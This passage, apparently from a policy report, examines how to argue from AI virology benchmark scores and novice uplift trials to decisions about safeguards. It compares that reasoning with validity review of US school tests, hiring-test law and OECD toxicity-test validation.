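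These bounds also assume that results on different questions are independent. Suppose the 100 questions come in 25 groups of four, each group about the same experiment, and that results within a group correlate at 0.3. The test then provides about as much information as 53 independent questions, and the upper bound rises to 68 percent. The model may also have seen the questions in training. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two other benchmarks posted in full online, where developers could find them when collecting training data.

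The hardest condition to satisfy is that the questions are random draws from a population, because it isn't obvious what the population is. Experts wrote questions they found difficult and relevant, but novices could run into much more basic problems.

### From questions to the laboratory

In a laboratory, the relevant quantity is *uplift*, how much better people perform with a model than without it. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial run by Active Site, another nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the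 filters for dangerous requests switched off.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that model parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, could try each task as often as they liked, and received no instructions beyond a goal for each task. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

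Only four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent. That difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In an analysis added afterward, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduction of about a quarter and more than a doubling, though they estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85 percent.

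The trial is too imprecise to show that the high scores on virology questions were misleading. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result was likely even if the models helped that much. The trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

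The trial also measured something different from the test. A test score measures how well a model answers an expert's question, while the trial's results depend on what a novice asks and does with the reply. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which questions to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Their data fit this explanation loosely. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded an image, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

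Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap without a laboratory. They had novices answer questions from eight sets of biology tasks, with or without models, and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without, a far larger uplift than Hong and colleagues found. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, aided novices scored 28 percent, above the experts' average, while the latest models scored 57 percent alone in May 2026. Some of that gap is because the novices used older models. Still, a regulator who cares about novices would get quite different impressions from the two scores.

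*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyzes the laboratory trial and suggests another explanation, that the models were often wrong. It uses notebooks and chat transcripts to reconstruct what participants did in a planning step that requires only a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 participants with models as passing this step. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made it look as if most people failed for lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. If only those 29 had a real chance, the success rate at the bench was 41 percent instead of 21.

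Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway. SecureBio also has some stake in the matter, since it built the virology test and took part in the reanalysis. But the finding changes the forecast, because better models should help if the obstacle was bad advice but may not help much if it was hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of those newer models, so larger uplift is still a prediction.

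But none of these studies could show where the threshold belongs. Hong and colleagues compared people who had models with people who didn't. They did not compare models with different scores, so even a clear result would not have shown that higher-scoring models help more, let alone that a model scoring 60 percent is dangerous and one scoring 57 percent isn't. Testing that would require giving several models with different scores to separate, randomly chosen groups of novices.

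The trial therefore neither confirms nor refutes the idea that a high score means dangerous help. It found no clear effect, so someone who wants safeguards can't cite the fact that o3 outscored the virologists as proof of uplift. But the trial tested older models, its estimate allows for substantial uplift, and Hong and colleagues say it may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case, so the developer can't cite the trial as proof that a score of 57 percent is safe.

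### What the mistakes cost

The developer still has to choose, despite so much uncertainty about extrapolation. To do that, it needs to know how likely the capability is given the score and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Say that a model has the capability if it would at least double a novice's chances in the laboratory, and that before the test the developer puts the probability of this at 20 percent. Suppose the test has a *sensitivity* of 0.90, which means that 90 percent of models with the capability score at or above the threshold, and a *specificity* of 0.70, which means that 70 percent of models without it score below. All of these numbers are invented. Out of 100 such models:

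| Score | Have the capability | Lack it | Chance of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent or more | 18 | 24 | 18 of 42, or 43 percent |
| Below 60 percent | 2 | 56 | 2 of 58, or 3.4 percent |

A low score looks like good news, since it cuts the probability from 20 percent to 3.4. Whether that is low enough depends on the costs. If releasing a capable model without the safeguards is 50 times as costly as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one, the safeguards are worth having whenever

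$$50p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, } p > \tfrac{1}{51} \approx 2\%$$

where *p* is the probability that the model has the capability. Both 43 percent and 3.4 percent are above 2 percent. The developer should add the safeguards whatever the score is, so the test can't change the decision and there is no point in running it for this purpose.

Now suppose that the sensitivity is 0.98. The chance that a low-scoring model has the capability falls to 0.7 percent, and a low score does justify leaving the safeguards off. Adding up the mistakes over 100 models gives the same answer, with one needless set of safeguards as the unit of cost:

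| Policy | Needless safeguards | Capable models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on every model | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Follow the score, sensitivity 0.90 | 24 | 2 | 124 |
| Follow the score, sensitivity 0.98 | 24 | 0.4 | 44 |
| Safeguards on no model | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |

With a sensitivity of 0.90, following the score is worse than ignoring it. This would be true even if the test never flagged a harmless model, because the two misses would cost 100, while safeguards for every model would cost 80. The developer has to establish a sensitivity above about 94 percent. One way to raise sensitivity is to lower the threshold. If a lower threshold catches 98 percent of capable models but clears only 40 percent of harmless ones, the total cost is 68, still less than 80.

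Sampling error from the 100 questions also reduces sensitivity. A capable model whose true success rate is 62 percent would score below 60 about 30 percent of the time. And the calculation treats all scores below the threshold alike, though a model that scores 57 is presumably more likely to have the capability than one that scores 10. The 3.4 percent estimate is therefore probably too low for the model in question.

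In practice, a sensitivity figure like 0.98 will be an expert's judgment, because there are too few models to measure it. Even to show with 95 percent confidence that the sensitivity exceeds 94 percent, the developer would need about 52 models known to have the capability, and the test would have to catch all of them. Nobody has 52 such models, and it is hard to see how anyone could get them, since confirming the capability in even one would take a laboratory trial. The models would also have to be reasonably independent. Reynolds points out that 20 outputs from one model aren't 20 systems, and models that share training data or ancestry have a milder version of the same problem. The argument should therefore identify the figure as a judgment and show how far it can fall before the decision changes.

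The ratio of 50 is just as uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* contains the one relevant forecast. The forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would coincide with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. So they expect risk to rise much less than laboratory success, presumably because a would-be attacker faces other obstacles.

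Suppose the forecasters are right, the chance of an outbreak is 1 percent, and an outbreak would cost €500 billion. Doubling the chance adds €5 billion in expected harm, which is 50 times the €100 million cost of the safeguards. If the chance is only 0.1 percent before doubling, the ratio is 5. A low score on the test with a sensitivity of 0.90 is enough to justify leaving the safeguards off at any ratio below 28. A tenfold disagreement about the baseline risk would not be unusual, and here it reverses the decision. The calculation also assumes that one model causes the whole increase and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. Both assumptions make the safeguards look better than they are.

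Two people can therefore accept the same score and the same evidence about the test and still disagree about the safeguards. So the argument should include the prior probability and the cost ratio. Someone other than the developer should choose both, because the developer pays for the safeguards and the public would bear most of the harm from an outbreak.

### Whether the links form a chain

Suppose that the developer manages to support each claim separately. It buys more questions, finds a laboratory study and writes down its costs. Reynolds's warning that well-supported links can fail to form a chain applies to this argument almost everywhere. His check compares five features of the evidence at each join:

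| | The question set | The laboratory trial | The decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One model alone | A novice with several models and the internet | The released model, with whatever tools its users add |
| Cases | Experts' troubleshooting questions | Five tasks in an equipped laboratory | Attempts at misuse |
| Conditions | A standard prompt | Eight weeks without outside help | Any length of time, perhaps with help |
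| Outcome | Share of questions fully correct | Share of novices who succeed | Harm that the safeguards prevent |
| Period | The day of the test | June to August 2025 | As long as the model is in use |

The columns differ in every row. Neither study uses the other's result, although the shared word "virology" makes the question set and the trial look like neighboring steps. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so someone would have to show whether models help with those too.

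Matching all five features would still not be enough, and Reynolds explains why with a formula. Adapted to this case, it breaks the effect of a model's score into the quality of its advice and what novices achieve with that advice:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{score}) = \sum_{a} P(\text{success} \mid \text{advice} = a, \text{score}) \, P(\text{advice} = a \mid \text{score})$$

One study might measure how often models with different scores give correct advice. Another might measure how often novices succeed after correct and after incorrect advice, averaged over all the models. The formula requires these success rates *at a given score*, and the averages can replace them only if, for each kind of advice, novices succeed equally often whatever the model's score.

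In an invented example, a high-scoring model gives correct advice to 80 novices out of 100, and a low-scoring model to 40 out of 100. Over both models together, novices succeed 30 percent of the time after correct advice and 5 percent of the time after incorrect advice. Combining the studies, an evaluator predicts 25 successes with the high-scoring model and 15 with the low-scoring one. But the high-scoring model writes like a specialist, so only 20 percent of novices can carry out its correct advice, while 50 percent can carry out the other model's plainer correct advice. The actual results are 17 successes with the high-scoring model and 23 with the low-scoring one. The studies contain no errors and cover the same novices, tasks and models, yet the evaluator would put the safeguards on the wrong model. In reality, the prediction could just as easily understate the high-scoring model's advantage,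 if high-scoring models are also better at explaining themselves.

Some evaluators try to handle a weak chain by discounting it. William Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* proposes, as a heuristic and not a theorem, multiplying the validity that survives each stage of an evaluation. A process that loses 30 percent of the valid signal when it generates tasks, 20 percent when it simulates users and 25 percent when it grades the answers would keep 42 percent. The heuristic is a useful reminder that moderate losses add up to a large one, but using such a number in a decision about safeguards would be a mistake. If a reviewer is 90 percent confident in each of the four claims about the virology score, multiplying gives 66 percent, but the right figure could be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent, depending on whether the claims tend to fail together. All of these figures also assume that each claim's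 conclusion is what the next claim needs, which the table gives reason to doubt.

Reynolds concedes that a complete argument in Kane's sense would already include the assumptions linking one study to the next, but he objects that they are easy to leave out when different teams produce the evidence, as they did here. He also distinguishes three relations between studies that are often confused. In *composition*, one study's conclusion is the next one's premise. In *convergence*, separate studies bear on the same claim. In *replacement*, direct evidence about the target makes the longer inference unnecessary. The laboratory trial is closest to replacement, because its evidence about novices' uplift from mid-2025 models does not depend on any virology test.

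That suggests the developer could avoid most of the chain by running a trial with the new model. The trial would be expensive, because it would need many participants. If about 6.6 percent of novices finish the core tasks without a model, detecting a doubling of that rate with 80 percent probability would take roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. The developer could recruit fewer people by choosing a task that more novices can finish, but it would then again have to argue from an easy task to a hard one.

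## School and hiring tests in the United States

American law already makes some organizations defend the tests they use. State education departments have to show the federal government that their school tests are valid, and panels of experts review the evidence. Employers may have to defend a hiring test in court, but usually only if it screens out one group, such as women or Black applicants, at a much higher rate than another.

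### What school test scores trigger

The Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965, which Congress last rewrote in 2015, requires every state to test students in reading and mathematics each year from grade 3 to grade 8 and once in high school. States must also test science at least three times. Each state uses these scores and other measures, such as graduation rates, to identify at least the lowest-performing 5 percent of the schools that receive federal money for poor students. The school district must write an improvement plan for each of these schools, and the state must take stronger action if a school doesn't improve within a few years.

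A rule about the bottom 5 percent depends on rankings, which tend to change less than scores when the test changes, as they did in the ImageNet study. A regulator could similarly impose duties on the few highest-scoring AI models. But that rule would cover those few models and no others, whether all models were dangerous or none were.

The law also requires an annual test for students who are still learning English. States do use a fixed cutoff for this test, and a school can end a student's language support if the student scores high enough. A high score here lifts an obligation, as a low score does on a test of an AI model's hacking ability, and in both cases a mistaken score leaves someone without protection.

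### What the reviewers want to see

A state with a new test has to submit evidence of its quality for what the government calls peer review. The U.S. Department of Education (2018) set out the criteria in a guide for states. The guide relies on professional standards, chiefly the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose 2014 edition names five sources of validity evidence. Four of them have their own criterion in the guide:

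| Source of evidence | What it should show | Example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | The questions cover what the test is supposed to measure. | An independent study comparing the test with the state's academic standards |
| Response processes | Test takers reach their answers in the intended way. | Sessions in which researchers examine how students work through the questions |
| Internal structure | The parts of the test relate to each other as expected. | Correlations among subscores |
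| Relations to other variables | Scores agree with other signs of the same ability. | Correlations with other tests, college enrollment or teachers' judgments |
| Consequences | Using the scores has the intended effects and no serious bad ones. | No criterion of its own |

The missing criterion, consequences, bears most directly on the decision. States have to document how they intend to use the scores, and reviewers could ask about consequences under the general heading of validity. But a state can satisfy the four specific criteria without showing that improvement plans help failing schools.

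The five sources of evidence also apply to grading, whether by people or software. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) compare the evidence needed when essay tests are graded by people, older scoring software or large language models. A testing company can document human graders' training and monitor how often they agree. Older scoring software uses features that experts chose to match the scoring rules. A large language model needs more evidence than that software because its scores are hard to explain and may be inconsistent. The same concern arises when evaluators use one AI model to grade another.

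The Department chooses the reviewers, typically three per state, for their technical knowledge and their experience with state tests. It screens them for conflicts of interest and keeps their names secret. Each reviewer reads the submission alone before the team meets to discuss it. The team produces one set of notes, but its members don't have to agree, and the Assistant Secretary for Elementary and Secondary Education makes the decision. *Federal Review Puts State Tests Under Scrutiny* (Olson, 2005) points out that the reviewers see documents about the tests and not the tests themselves. This makes it hard for them to notice bad questions, though they can still notice that a study is missing.

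The guide also says that a state needs a new review after any *significant change*, meaning one that clearly changes the interpretation of the scores. Examples are moving a test entirely from paper to computer, comprehensively revising the cutoffs, or using the test for a new purpose. Training the graders online instead of in person is inconsequential. Changing the number of questions by more than a few falls in between and may require a review. AI evaluators often change their tests and elicitation methods, so a validity requirement for AI would need a similar list.

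### Georgia's English test

In 2019 Georgia submitted evidence for ACCESS, its test for English learners, and for an alternate version for students with severe cognitive disabilities. The U.S. Department of Education's *ACCESS Peer Review Letter* (2019) is dated September 12 and followed a review in April. The criteria for English-learner tests cover most of Kane's chain of inferences, from a student's answers to a school's decision to end her language support.

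An English test produces separate scores for speaking, listening, reading and writing, and the state has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the cutoff is 4, and a student scores 5 in three skills and 2 in writing. Her average is 4.25, so she passes if the state lets strong skills make up for weak ones but fails if it requires a 4 in every skill. Either method may be defensible, but the state has to justify its choice and document the reasons.

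*Generalization.* The state reports how precise the scores are near each cutoff and estimates how consistently the test classifies students. If many students would change categories with a different set of questions, a single result is a poor reason to end a student's support.

*Extrapolation.* The guide suggests studies showing that students who pass know enough English to learn reading, mathematics and science at their grade level. A state can do this by tracking how students who passed do in ordinary classes. This is much better evidence than the virology developer could get, because the real task is legal and thousands of students attempt it every year.

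*Decision.* Reviewers examine the cutoffs under a separate set of criteria. None of the validity criteria covers whether students near the cutoff do better with or without continued support, which schools need to know.

If a state in Georgia's position had no study of how students who pass its test do in class, the Assistant Secretary would list the study as missing evidence. The Department and the state would then agree on a plan and schedule for supplying it. Meanwhile, the state would still have to test its English learners every year.

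### What happens to states that fall short

In its decision letters since 2016, the Department has rated tests as meeting, substantially meeting, partially meeting or not meeting the requirements. A test that substantially meets them usually lacks some documents, and one that partially meets them has bigger gaps. The law allows the Department to withhold some of a state's money for administering the program, but a poor rating does not cancel the scores.

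This amounts to another default rule, in which the score keeps its effects while its user repairs the argument. The rule makes sense for school tests because a state can't easily replace a test mid-year, and a flawed reading test probably still identifies most of the weakest schools. It would be risky for a rule-out claim about an AI model, because the developer could release the model while still looking for evidence that it is safe.

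The timing has a similar weakness. A state submits its evidence about six months after it first uses a new test and before it uses the test again, so the first year's scores can affect schools before any reviewer has seen the argument. If districts want to replace the state's high school test with a nationally recognized one, however, the state has to submit the evidence before any district uses the replacement.

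In December 2012 the Department suspended peer review while many states were adopting new standards and tests. McNeil (2013), in *Peer Review of State Assessments Put on Hold*, reports that this left 15 states without federally approved tests until at least the spring of 2015. The Department said it wanted to revise the process to reflect advances in testing, and it resumed reviews in September 2015. The timing was awkward because review is most useful when many states are replacing their tests, but without the pause those states would have had to defend tests they were about to abandon. The law still requires the reviews, and the Kentucky Department of Education's *ESEA State Assessment Peer Review* (2026) describes them as a current federal obligation.

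### What gets in the way of validation

Even with professional standards and, for state tests, federal reviewers, test makers tend to supply the easier kinds of evidence. In 2008 the measurement researcher Gregory Cizek and two colleagues examined published reviews of 283 educational and psychological tests. They often found evidence about content or correlations with other measures, but they found evidence about response processes for fewer than 3 percent of the tests, and evidence about consequences was just as rare. Some test makers may have had evidence that the reviewers didn't mention. Still, the pattern fits Kane's warning that people without a plan will collect whatever evidence is easiest to get.

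The Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022) calls evidence about consequences central to nearly all testing programs. Its writer, who also co-wrote the validity chapter in a new edition of the field's handbook, says he and Cizek have long disagreed about the role of consequences. He thinks Kane's approach has helped validation more than anything else in modern theory, but that a full network of claims, warrants and backing can overwhelm people so much that they never carry out the studies.

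In his view, the worst theoretical obstacle is that the *Standards* and most of the leading theorists give little guidance on how to combine the evidence, such as how to weigh a good content study against a weak correlation. The studies also take years, so an evaluator rarely has all the results at once. When the evidence is bad, the users of a running program look for ways to improve it and almost never abandon it. One group of test developers has responded with a "validity scorecard", which summarizes the evidence for each claim so that people without technical training can discuss it.

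A scorecard would help a regulator too, but it wouldn't show how to combine its entries into one decision. A regulator that has to decide this month whether a model may go on sale can't keep validating indefinitely. It could decide in advance which failures are disqualifying. For a hacking test, it might accept weak evidence that subscores correlate as expected, but it would not accept a failure to elicit the model's full capability.

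The same author names two practical obstacles. Test developers and test users each say that the other is responsible for validation, and federal peer review distracts states from doing meaningful validation of their own. The second complaint is serious because peer review exists to encourage that work, and plausible because a state testing office has limited staff and the federal submission has a deadline. When reviews were about to resume, a former head of testing in Louisiana told Education Week (2015) that they would be "a big amount of work for the assessment staff". Even if peer review distracts states, its criteria may still be sound. The Center for Assessment's *Peer Review* describes a change of mind on a related point, concluding that even new kinds of tests, such as those that spread testing over the school year, can meet the existing criteria.

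### Hiring tests and the burden of proof

Nobody has to approve a hiring test before an employer uses it. The rules grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants and employees at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements still violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Lawyers call this *disparate-impact* liability.

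A lawsuit of this kind now has three steps:

1. The person challenging the test shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

The third step resembles Kane's condition that a decision rule should compare well with the alternatives. The rule for the second step has changed more than once. In 1989 the Supreme Court required employers only to produce some evidence of a business reason and left the burden of persuasion on the challenger. Congress shifted that burden to employers in 1991.

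In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which explain how an employer can meet its burden. Under the Guidelines, using a test with an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated the test. The Guidelines don't require validation if the test has no adverse impact.

Under the *four-fifths rule*, enforcers generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 21 of 50 women pass a test. The women's pass rate is 42 percent, which is only 70 percent of the men's 60 percent rate, so the employer may have to defend the test. If three more women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 80 percent.

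The ratio does not account for sample size. If 6 of 10 men and 2 of 5 women pass, the ratio is 67 percent, but the rates would be equal if one more woman passed. If 6,000 of 10,000 men and 2,450 of 5,000 women pass, the ratio is 82 percent, which is above the four-fifths threshold, although chance is very unlikely to produce so large a gap. The Guidelines therefore allow enforcers to also consider statistical significance.

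An employer who has to validate a test can choose from three kinds of study. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks the Guidelines, counts the items of documentation that they call essential for each:

| Kind of study | What the employer shows | An example | Essential items |
|---|---|---|---|
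| Criterion-related | Scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance. | Warehouse workers with higher scores make fewer errors. | 34 |
| Content | The test is a representative sample of important parts of the job. | Applicants for a typing job type a letter. | 19 |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job. | A test measures spatial reasoning, which crane operators need. | 25 |

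A study without an essential item is incomplete unless the employer can justify leaving it out. The Office of Legal Counsel calls this level of detail overbearing and cites a legal scholar who finds the requirements incomprehensible to a typical employer. One example it gives is the duty to report statistical adjustments for unreliable measurements or a restricted range of scores.

That requirement is technical, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose test scores correlate at only 0.25 with supervisors' ratings of the people an employer hired. The employer may fairly object that the ratings are unreliable and that it never saw how the rejected applicants would have done. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, and scores vary 1.5 times as much among applicants as among the people hired, the standard corrections give:

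$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.5}} \approx 0.35, \qquad \frac{1.5 \times 0.35}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35^2\,(1.5^2 - 1)}} \approx 0.49$$

The corrections nearly double the correlation without any new data. They may be right, but the result depends on the two assumed figures, and a challenger who sees only "0.49" can't question those figures. An AI developer could make similar adjustments, for example by excluding exercises it considers broken, so a reviewer would need to see the score before and after the adjustments.

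### Why Albemarle's study failed

Four years after *Griggs*, the Supreme Court examined a validation study in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975). The company required applicants for skilled lines of work at its North Carolina paper mill to pass two general ability tests. Four months before the trial, it hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study that company staff carried out without his supervision. The staff compared employees' test scores with supervisors' rankings in ten groups of jobs.

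The Court found four faults:

- *The results were patchy.* The two tests together had a significant correlation with the rankings in only two of the ten groups.
- *The rankings had no clear basis.* The company asked supervisors which of two workers did a better job but did not say what "better" meant.
- *The study covered the wrong jobs.* Most of the groups were near the top of their lines of work, while the company used the tests to choose people for jobs at the bottom.
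- *The study covered the wrong people.* It examined experienced white workers, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white.

Reynolds's check would catch the last two faults, since the cases in the study don't match the cases in the decision. AI developers could easily repeat these faults. A study might show that exercise scores track real hacking success when experts operate older models. The developer would still need a reason to apply that result to a new model used by beginners.

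The four faults are also quite easy to explain to someone with no training in statistics. The judges had to ask who was in the study, what the company had measured and how it used the tests, but they did not have to recalculate anything or choose between theories of validity. So a generalist can catch some serious errors in a validity argument, at least when an opponent has a reason to point them out.

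### The retreat from the Guidelines

The federal government is now dismantling this system. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026 concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of the employers' likely intent. Under its interpretation of Title VII, aptitude tests are presumed to be related to the job, and an employer has to show only that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose.

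Under the Guidelines, a test with an adverse impact is illegal if it has no validity evidence, whereas the opinion would make it lawful unless the challenger can show that it is irrational or that an equally effective alternative exists. Most employers would then have little reason to pay for a validity study other than to find out whether their test works.

The opinion also makes an argument about incentives that deserves consideration even apart from the constitutional question. An employer with a disparity can pay for a validation study that a court may reject, or it can remove the disparity by changing whom it hires. The Office of Legal Counsel cites New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department faced this choice when white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city discarded the results, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself illegal discrimination.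 AI developers facing costly duties have a similar reason to lower a score instead of defending the test.

The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from civil service rules in July, and that the Labor Department rescinded its version for federal contractors, effective October 26. On October 16, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the main parts of its own version. The Commission planned to act on the rule in November 2026 and make it effective in January 2027. Until then, the Guidelines remain in place for private employers.

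Title VII itself hasn't changed. An employer whose test causes a disparity still has to show that the test is job-related, but will no longer have official instructions for doing so. Courts may still treat the Guidelines' principles as persuasive, and New Jersey and Illinois have adopted their own rules covering AI hiring tools. Federal enforcement has become unlikely. The National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026) predicts that the Commission will leave disparate-impact complaints about criminal records to private lawsuits.

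### Review by default or challenge afterwards

Every test that federal law requires goes through peer review, whether or not anyone complains, while a hiring test is challenged in court only if it produces a disparity and someone is willing to sue. If an employer used a test that predicted nothing, but the test rejected all groups at about the same rate, nobody would have a reason under Title VII to ask for a validity argument.

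Lawsuits have the advantage of involving an opponent who wants to find faults in the evidence. Albemarle's workers had a strong reason to look for them in the company's study, whereas a peer reviewer reads what the state chooses to send and has no stake in the outcome. The hiring system may also be harder for a government to suspend. The Education Department chose to stop all peer reviews for almost three years, but private plaintiffs can still sue employers even if the EEOC no longer prioritizes such cases.

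Waiting for a challenge means that the validity argument comes late. Albemarle used its tests for years before it tried to validate them, and by then it wanted a study that would win a lawsuit. A court can order back pay or a job for a rejected applicant, but no comparable remedy exists for an outbreak that an AI model helped to cause.

A challenge also requires someone who knows that the score has harmed them. Rejected applicants know that they didn't get the job, but if a developer wrongly concludes from a low score that its model can't help with biological weapons, the people in danger won't know about the mistake. A low score that lifts an obligation therefore needs review before anyone relies on it. Allowing challenges afterwards works better for high scores, because the developer knows at once that it has new duties, has the data to dispute them, and can comply during the dispute.

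## Formal validation of toxicity test methods

The result of a toxicity test can determine how regulators classify a chemical, what warnings its label carries and where companies may use it. In the European Union, for example, a chemical that causes skin allergies needs a warning on its label, and the rules for tattoo inks limit how much of it an ink may contain. Companies sometimes fight a classification in court, as they did over titanium dioxide, but the argument about the test itself usually comes years earlier, when someone has to show that a new test works before regulators in different countries will rely on it.

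This validation covers the method, not each result. Once regulators accept a test for skin allergies, a company can use it on a new dye or preservative without justifying the test again.

### Who validates the tests

In the United States, the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM) evaluates new toxicity tests, especially those that would replace animals, use fewer of them or cause them less pain. It began as a standing committee in 1997, and an act of Congress made it permanent in 2000. Its members now come from 17 federal agencies.

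ICCVAM's early criteria influenced the international criteria that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2005 as Guidance Document 34. Guidance Document 34 calls for evidence of a test's *reliability*, the extent to which laboratories can repeat its results, and its *relevance*, the extent to which it measures or predicts the effect that matters for a particular purpose. It also states that a test method is "never valid in an absolute sense", much as Cronbach and Meehl had said about psychological tests 50 years earlier.

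The OECD's approval matters because of Mutual Acceptance of Data, an agreement from 1981. If a laboratory in one member country follows an OECD test guideline and the OECD's principles of Good Laboratory Practice, the other members must accept its data. Good Laboratory Practice is a quality system that governments introduced in the 1970s after regulators received fraudulent results. The agreement saves companies from repeating a test in every country where they want to sell a chemical, but each government still decides which tests to require and how to act on the results.

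### From a laboratory method to an official guideline

A new method usually goes through seven steps, though the order can vary and some of them may overlap:

1. *Test definition.* The developer states what the test measures, what its results are for and how to turn a measurement into a conclusion, and writes a detailed protocol.
2. *Within-laboratory reproducibility.* Staff in one laboratory test the same chemicals several times and compare the results.
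3. *Between-laboratory reproducibility.* The developer teaches the protocol to other laboratories. In a *ring trial*, usually at least three laboratories test the same chemicals, which carry codes so that nobody knows what they are.
4. *Predictive capacity.* The developer compares the results with the known effects of *reference chemicals*. This gives the test's sensitivity (for harmful chemicals) and specificity (for harmless ones).
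5. *Applicability domain.* The developer states which kinds of chemicals the test works for.
6. *Independent review.* Experts with no stake in the method examine the evidence.
7. *Adoption.* The member countries agree by consensus to make the method an OECD test guideline, which brings it under Mutual Acceptance of Data.

In Kane's terms, the second and third steps support scoring and generalization, and the fourth and fifth support extrapolation. None of the steps supports the decision, because a test can pass them all even if no one has shown that a warning label prevents allergies.

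A test's applicability domain can differ for positive and negative results. One skin allergy test that uses human cells missed many chemicals that dissolve much better in fat than in water. Under its guideline, users should therefore disregard negative results for such chemicals but can still use positive ones.

### The mouse test for skin allergies

Skin allergies from contact with chemicals affect about 20 percent of people, according to *Evaluation of the Global Performance of Eight In Silico Skin Sensitization Models*. Toxicologists call a chemical that causes such an allergy a *skin sensitizer*. For many years, the standard way to identify one was the local lymph node assay, a test on mice that had been formally validated.

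*Methyl methacrylate and respiratory sensitization* describes the procedure. Laboratory staff put the chemical on the ears of mice for three days in a row. Three days later they inject a radioactive building block of DNA, which dividing cells absorb. After five hours they remove the lymph nodes near the ears and measure their radioactivity, which indicates how fast the immune cells there are multiplying. A chemical counts as a sensitizer if the cells multiply more than three times as fast as in mice that received only the solvent. Like the invented hacking test, this test uses a threshold to turn a continuous measurement into a yes or a no.

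Repeating an animal test often gives a different result. *Analysis of Publically Available Skin Sensitization Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014* cites a study that retested 22 of the standard chemicals for the mouse skin sensitization test and reproduced the expected result for only 77 percent of them. For other animal tests, *Predicting toxicity of chemicals*, which argues that software does better than animals, reports that a repeat test confirms a toxic finding only 69 percent of the time on average.

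The OECD's own experts are more positive about the mouse test. Their *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) reports that the test's classifications are highly reproducible once poor studies are excluded. They traced the remaining disagreements to chemicals close to a cutoff and to cases in which experts had overruled the standard rules. They call this conclusion preliminary because few chemicals have several good mouse studies.

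### Replacing the mouse with a set of rules

In 2013 the EU completed its ban on animal testing for cosmetics ingredients, which made a replacement for the mouse test urgent. By then scientists understood quite well how a skin allergy develops. *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals* lists four key events: the chemical binds to proteins in the skin, skin cells react, the immune system's sentinel cells become active, and other immune cells multiply. The mouse test measures the last event. Laboratories can measure each of the other three without a living animal, but none of these tests was good enough to replace the mouse test on its own.

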